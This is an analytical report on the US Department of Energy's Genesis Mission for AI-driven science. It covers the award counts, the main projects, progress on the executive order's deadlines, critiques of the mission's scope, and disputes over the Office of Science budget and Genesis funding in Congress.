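DOE's main call for research proposals offered $293 million in two phases. Phase I is for initial projects, and Phase II is for large teams that must include national laboratories, companies, and universities or other nonprofits.

Gil told reporters that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals in response, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). This shows that researchers wanted the money, but it is weaker evidence that they thought AI was the best way to do their science, because scientists short of money tend to apply for whatever funding is available.

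DOE announced 278 awards on 22 July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The announcement included a standard warning that selection does not commit DOE to provide funding, because each team still had to negotiate terms and DOE could withdraw. The number of projects funded may therefore differ from the number selected.

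DOE added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million, and six Phase I awards on 8 October. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297, but the 278 earlier awards plus these 18 make 296.

The missing project is probably Prometheus, a nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, a partner, described it in July as the first Phase II award. If DOE's 278 projects were all Phase I and it counted Prometheus separately, the total comes to 297. DOE has not confirmed this, and its July announcement leaves the count unclear because it lists a $60 million nuclear energy project, evidently Prometheus, "among the selected projects".

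Prometheus and the 12 projects from October are only 13 of the 297 projects, but they account for $219 million, or about three-quarters, of the original $293 million. Unless DOE has increased the total, the other 284 share about $74 million, an average of roughly $260,000 each. That would pay for a small team to try out an idea for about a year.

### What the projects are trying to do

Prometheus, the largest project at $60 million over three years, is meant to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. It fits a DOE challenge to at least halve the time that reactor projects take and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent. Earlier work at Idaho used digital twins, computer models of real equipment that engineers can test and adjust before touching the equipment. AI could also help with the long safety documents that a reactor needs for its licence. The targets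 look ambitious, because neither digital twins nor help with documents would do much about a shortage of welders or a late delivery of steel.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads another Phase II project, which will build a digital twin of SPARC, the company's demonstration fusion device. Experiments on a fusion device are expensive and a bad setting can damage it, so operators would like to try settings on a model first. Once SPARC is running, its behavior will show whether the twin's predictions are accurate.

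A project at the University of California San Diego will be easier to check because it has a numerical target. The team plans to make the database of known RNA structures five times larger, then use it to train models that could help engineer crops and microbes. RNA carries and regulates genetic instructions in cells, and its shape affects what it does. Shortage of data is a common obstacle in this kind of work, so a larger database would be useful to other scientists even if the team's own models performed poorly.

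DOE's October announcement described these projects as using "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The project descriptions are much more modest and are mostly about models for particular scientific problems.

Public information about the nuclear weapons work covers goals better than projects. One of DOE's 26 challenges calls for a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a model linking the laboratories that design weapons to the plants that make them. Designers could then learn early that a plant would struggle to make a part, and change the design before anyone had spent months on it. IFP's summary says the purpose is to shorten the cycle between design and production for new weapons. Another challenge would use AI and automated testing to develop and certify weapon materials faster. It is unclear which awards, if any, serve these two goals, and NNSA would have reason to keep the details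 classified.

### Progress against the order's deadlines

DOE could have met most of the Genesis order's seven first-year deadlines without telling anyone, so the public evidence is patchy.

| Due | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February |
| 30 days after the list | White House coordinates an expanded list | White House announced challenges across several agencies in July |
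| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing | Unclear; an internal inventory would be enough |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose first data and models | Unclear; DOE had funded platform work by mid-2026 |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Unclear; DOE funded four robotics testbeds in October |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on one challenge | Promised in early 2026; unclear whether it took place |
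| 24 November 2026 | First annual report to the president | DOE issued an anniversary fact sheet, which is not the same thing |

Public dates are weak evidence of whether DOE met the order's deadlines. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) records that DOE published its list of scientific challenges 20 days after the first deadline. But the order only required DOE to send the list to the White House by January, and DOE may have done so on time.

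The August demonstration matters most. Early in 2026, Gil told FedScoop that later that year DOE would show a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use. DOE had not yet decided what form the demonstration would take. Lux was still under construction in July, so any demonstration in August would almost certainly have had to run on other machines, which the order would have allowed.

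The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) describes $30 million in robotics funding over three years for four laboratory-led testbeds. These will develop robots and automation that other DOE laboratories can reuse. The Genesis order centres on a closed loop of AI and robotic experiments, which depends on equipment like this and is still at an early stage in most fields.

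### Are 26 challenges too many?

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks it is trying to do too much. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26 challenges. These range from particle physics to the cost of constructing buildings, and DOE drew most of them from research its laboratories were already doing. The call for proposals then listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

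IFP's more interesting objection is that DOE is running two different programmes at once. Solving a specific problem, such as cleaning up nuclear waste, requires data and experts from a few laboratories, while building a general AI platform for science requires common standards and software across all of them. The two overlap, but when they conflict, a manager's decision will often depend on which comes first, so IFP wants DOE to pick one as its priority.

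IFP also wants measurable outcomes. Some challenges already have numerical targets. The grid challenge, for instance, calls for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and at least a 10 percent improvement in cost and reliability. Others have no clear test of success. IFP wants DOE to focus on work that companies are unlikely to do, such as basic science, classified research and planning for the electricity grid. It is more doubtful about DOE building new scientific models or robotic laboratories where private companies are moving quickly.

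It is unclear whether DOE has replied. Later decisions mostly broadened the effort rather than narrowing it. The White House added challenges in July, and DOE spread its first awards across all 50 states. IFP had predicted that a shorter list would be politically difficult because it would leave some laboratories, and their members of Congress, with less.

There is a reasonable case for starting broadly, though, because nobody knows in advance which fields AI will speed up most, and IFP itself expects the benefits to be uneven. Funding many small projects and then putting larger sums into the best is a sensible way to find out. DOE's two phases could work like that if it is willing to drop whole areas that do badly. The October awards concentrated money on a few teams, but those teams work on subjects as different as enzymes, geothermal energy and particle accelerators, so DOE has reduced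 the number of large projects much more than the number of goals.

### Measuring the scientific gain

The projects are too new to have produced much. DOE selected the first ones in July 2026, and its short descriptions cover what the teams plan to build. AMD's example of a measured result comes from the older Frontier supercomputer, where researchers cut the time for analysing plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute.

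That is a speed-up of at least 10,000 times, but the benefit to science depends on how much of their time the scientists spent waiting for the analysis. If a two-year project needed it once, they would save a week, or about 1 percent of their time. If they needed it every month, they would save nearly six months. They might also attempt studies that nobody would have considered when each run took a week, which could be worth more than the time saved. Readers cannot tell which of these cases applies from AMD's figure, the speed of a chip or the number of awards.

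In October DOE launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the goal of doubling scientific productivity. The Genesis call gives it an unusually good opportunity to measure the effect of its awards, because reviewers turned down about 94 percent of more than 5,000 proposals, and many of the teams just below the cut-off must have been almost as good as those just above it. By following both groups for several years and comparing their discoveries, DOE could estimate how much difference the awards had made. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra money, it would also need to follow similar teams with ordinary grants.

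## Where the money comes from and what it displaces

Congress has never given a separate budget to the DOE office that oversees the Genesis Mission. The large sums in news reports about the mission include a $1.2 billion request for AI computers, which Congress has so far turned down, and a pledge of more than $5 billion from federal agencies. DOE can spend only what Congress appropriates, and the amount clearly set aside for this kind of work is much smaller. A July 2025 budget law provided $150 million for AI models. It also gave NNSA $115 million for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Anything beyond that has to come from DOE's ordinary budgets, from money Congress meant for something else, or from partners.

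### The Office of Science budget

The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Office of Science |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Appropriated | $8.24 billion |
| 2026 | Requested | $7.09 billion |
| 2026 | Appropriated | $8.25 billion or $8.4 billion, depending on the source |
| 2027 | Requested | $7.14 billion |
| 2027 | House committee bill, not law | $8.53 billion |

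Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, compares the 2025 funding level with the 2026 request. Congress rejected the 2026 cut and gave the office a small increase, which Trump signed into law in January 2026. In April the administration asked for almost the same cut again.

Sources disagree about the size of the 2027 cut because they start from different 2026 figures. The Congressional Research Service starts from $8.25 billion, which makes the cut $1.11 billion, or 13 percent. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the office's budget and includes the Association of American Universities, puts the cut at $1.26 billion. That implies a starting point of $8.4 billion and a cut of 15 percent. House Appropriations Committee Democrats also gave $8.4 billion as the 2026 figure.

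The House Appropriations Committee calls the higher figure the "program level". This term usually covers everything a programme can spend in a year, including money from earlier laws, so the $8.25 billion is probably the new money alone. It is unclear where the other $150 million came from. The amount matches the sum for AI models in the 2025 budget law, but that could be a coincidence. The $1.26 billion figure is probably the better measure of how much less scientists would have to spend.

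### The $1.2 billion for AI computers

The administration made its main request for Genesis through DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum, asking Congress for $1.2 billion for the office in 2027. DOE created the office in late 2025. It is separate from the Office of Science, though both come under Gil. The money would help run Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrade the laboratories that house them, and support new work towards useful quantum computers (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*).

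The $1.2 billion request is about what Frontier and El Capitan cost together, and it is for machines whose main attraction was that companies would supply the hardware and capital. It is unclear how much of the money is for quantum work, but the request suggests that hosting these computers is expensive even when companies share the cost.

Electricity alone could be a large recurring expense. If Solstice's hardware were as efficient as Colossus 2, it would draw about 190 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a fairly typical industrial price, a year's power would cost about $130 million, more than a tenth of the Office of Science's budget for computing research and supercomputers. It is unclear whether DOE or its partners would pay for it.

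DOE wanted to take all of the $1.2 billion from funds that the 2021 infrastructure law provided for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks of hydrogen producers and users. DOE had not yet committed this money to particular contracts or grants, so Congress could redirect it. Because Congress had already appropriated the money, the administration left it out of DOE's headline request of $54.5 billion. The administration treated another $3.5 billion for coal, gas, nuclear and other round-the-clock power the same way.

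Under this accounting, the same request can correctly be described as a cut or an increase. The Office of Science alone would lose more than $1.1 billion. But the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds up all the offices under Gil, including the new one, and finds a rise of just over $115 million.

The committee also describes the $1.2 billion as money reallocated from the Office of Science, which conflicts with the accounts of Zhang and the Congressional Research Service. Those accounts are more convincing because they follow DOE's request, which names the infrastructure law as the source. On paper, the money would therefore come directly from hydrogen funding. The Office of Science would lose a similar amount in the same budget, but those savings would not pay for the AI computers.

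DOE could spend the hydrogen money only once and would then need another source for the computers' running costs. A cut to the Office of Science would have a longer-lasting effect because it would lower the starting point for the following year's negotiations.

### What the $5 billion counts

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies are involved. They include NASA, the National Science Foundation, and the health and defence departments. The National Institutes of Health launched a "Bio Genesis Mission" the same day. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) sets a goal of halving, within ten years, the time a discovery takes to reach the people who need it.

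It is unclear how the $5 billion is divided between agencies, which years it covers or how much of it is new. The timing suggests that little of it is. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget in July, so the total could include only money that agencies already had or money they hoped to get. Any money they already had was mostly relabelled from existing research or moved from something else.

The total is also easy to confuse with DOE's research awards. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, describes the money as going to 278 projects, but 278 is the number of awards that DOE announced on the same day, from a call worth $293 million. The $5 billion is about 17 times what the whole call could provide, and would average $18 million per project.

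Wilkinson reports that companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and usage credits. That is about three times the $800 million that DOE advertised earlier, and just as hard to value. Gil told Wilkinson that the Genesis consortium had about 70 member organisations in November, up from about 40 in July.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

The Energy Sciences Coalition objects most strongly to the 2027 request's proposed cuts to research, as opposed to buildings and equipment. By its count, the Office of Science's main research programmes would lose $890 million, or 34 percent. The table shows that count beside each division's full budget, which also includes facilities and construction.

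| Division | 2026 budget | 2027 request | House committee bill | Requested change in research, by the Coalition's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Energy Sciences | $2,678 million | $2,146 million | $2,779 million | −38% |
| High Energy Physics | $1,235 million | $1,120 million | $1,260 million | −34% |
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research | $1,116 million | $1,104 million | $1,175 million | −31% |
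| Nuclear Physics | $866 million | $791 million | $870 million | −30% |
| Biological and Environmental Research | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million | −65% |
| Fusion Energy Sciences | $806 million | $755 million | $800 million | +26% |

The computing division shows why the Coalition separates research from other spending. The division's total budget would barely change, but its funding for research in applied mathematics and computer science would fall by almost a third. That kind of research produces much of the software that makes a supercomputer useful, including methods for AI.

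The 34 percent figure needs some care, though, because it depends partly on judgements about which programmes to count. Those the Coalition counts received $2.64 billion in 2026, less than a third of the Office of Science's budget. The Coalition has fusion research rising by 26 percent, for instance, while Zhang puts the rise at 7 percent. The Coalition also has an interest in a bigger budget, and wants $9.5 billion for the office. Still, its basic point holds up, because Zhang also found that the cuts fell mostly on research.

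The Coalition expects more than 5,000 researchers to lose their place in DOE's work within a year because of the cuts. Some are laboratory staff, and others are students and academics whose projects would end. DOE projects 14,800 fewer users of its research facilities in 2027. More than 40,000 people use them now.

The Coalition supports AI funding. It asked for $400 million for AI work in the Office of Science, $30 million more than the administration did. But it objects to relying on leftover or redirected funds, which might not be available when researchers need them. It wants steady support for AI without cuts to long-term research already under way.

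Genesis explains at most part of the cut, because the administration asked for a nearly identical one in May 2025, six months before the Genesis order. The White House justified the deepest reductions, which are in environmental research, by its opposition to climate programmes. Nuclear weapons would also take far more new DOE money than AI. The 2027 request would raise NNSA's budget by $7.4 billion, about six times the sum sought for the Office of AI and Quantum.

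Genesis affects which research survives the cuts. DOE's plan for biological and environmental research, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". Atmospheric research would lose its funding, while climate modellers could keep some of theirs by using AI to improve their models. The administration probably would have proposed large cuts even without Genesis, but the mission gives researchers who use AI a better chance of avoiding them.

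A separate complaint concerns 2026. Congress had rejected the cuts and researchers expected normal funding, but by November there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research money to Genesis.

The AI funding DOE has announced is likely to displace some of its other research spending. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DOE announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at national laboratories. The later call for proposals offered $293 million. The $150 million in the 2025 budget law would cover only about a quarter of the $613 million total. The rest presumably comes from the regular budgets of DOE's research offices, in some cases over several years. If so, it leaves less for ordinary grants, unless those offices had spare money.

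Whether that counts as diverting research funds depends partly on what the winners do with the money. A team with a Genesis award for studying RNA is still doing biology, so biology as a whole may lose little. The losers would be biologists who don't need AI for their work and would otherwise have won a grant. They could reasonably feel that DOE had taken their money, even if all of it stayed in the right budget account and still funded biology.

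Gil disputed the reports when Zhang interviewed him for the mission's first anniversary. In a separate interview that month, he told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited by funding" and that he had spent many months pressing Congress for more. He called it a decade-long project that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". His push for new money is consistent with his denial, since it would let Genesis grow without taking from anyone. But an official who is short of money and must carry out a presidential order also has a strong reason to draw on existing budgets.

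DOE could largely settle the argument by publishing how much each division spent on ordinary grants and on Genesis awards in 2025 and 2026. If spending on ordinary grants fell sharply while Genesis awards rose and Congress's funding held steady, that would support the researchers' complaint.

### What Congress has done

House appropriators rejected the 2027 cuts in May 2026. Their bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, with an extra $59 million for its computing division. Representative Andrew Clyde of Georgia proposed cutting the office's funding to the level the president requested, but the committee voted this down after Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who wrote the bill, strongly opposed the cut. Fleischmann's Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge. The American Public Power Association puts Clyde's cut at $1.86 billion, but the difference between the bill and the request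 is $1.386 billion, so the association probably dropped a digit.

The committee supported Genesis in general but asked DOE for more detail about the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists. The committee gave the Office of AI and Quantum no funding, and its report on the bill does not mention the office.

The committee does not seem to object to repurposing money in principle. The same bill would move $2.675 billion of unspent infrastructure-law money to small nuclear reactors, on top of $3.1 billion that Congress moved to them in 2026. *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) described the bill as shifting DOE towards nuclear weapons, AI and computing. House appropriators apparently wanted more AI work but preferred to fund it through the established computing division.

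The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November, along with an explanatory statement of how it expects agencies to use the money. In the statement, the committee recommends up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson. That is 39 percent of the $1.2 billion the administration wanted for its new office, although the two sums cover somewhat different things.

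A ceiling would give Genesis the explicit support from Congress that it has mostly lacked, while limiting how much DOE could take for it from the three offices' budgets. Explanatory statements are not law in themselves, though agencies usually follow them. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* calls for stronger protections, because the group expects the administration to keep trying to delay and redirect research money.

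Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. DOE was running on a temporary law that continued 2026 funding until midnight on 11 December. Wilkinson reports that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion, but in the Senate only a committee had done so, by leaving it out of a draft, so negotiators could still restore some of it.

If they fail to agree, Congress may extend last year's funding again, as it did in 2025, when FASST lost the $100 million that Senate appropriators had recommended. Such extensions usually prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so DOE would probably have to keep paying for Genesis from existing research budgets, which would worsen the dispute over diverted money. Even the Senate's figure is only about a fifth of the $2.4 billion a year that senators first proposed for FASST.
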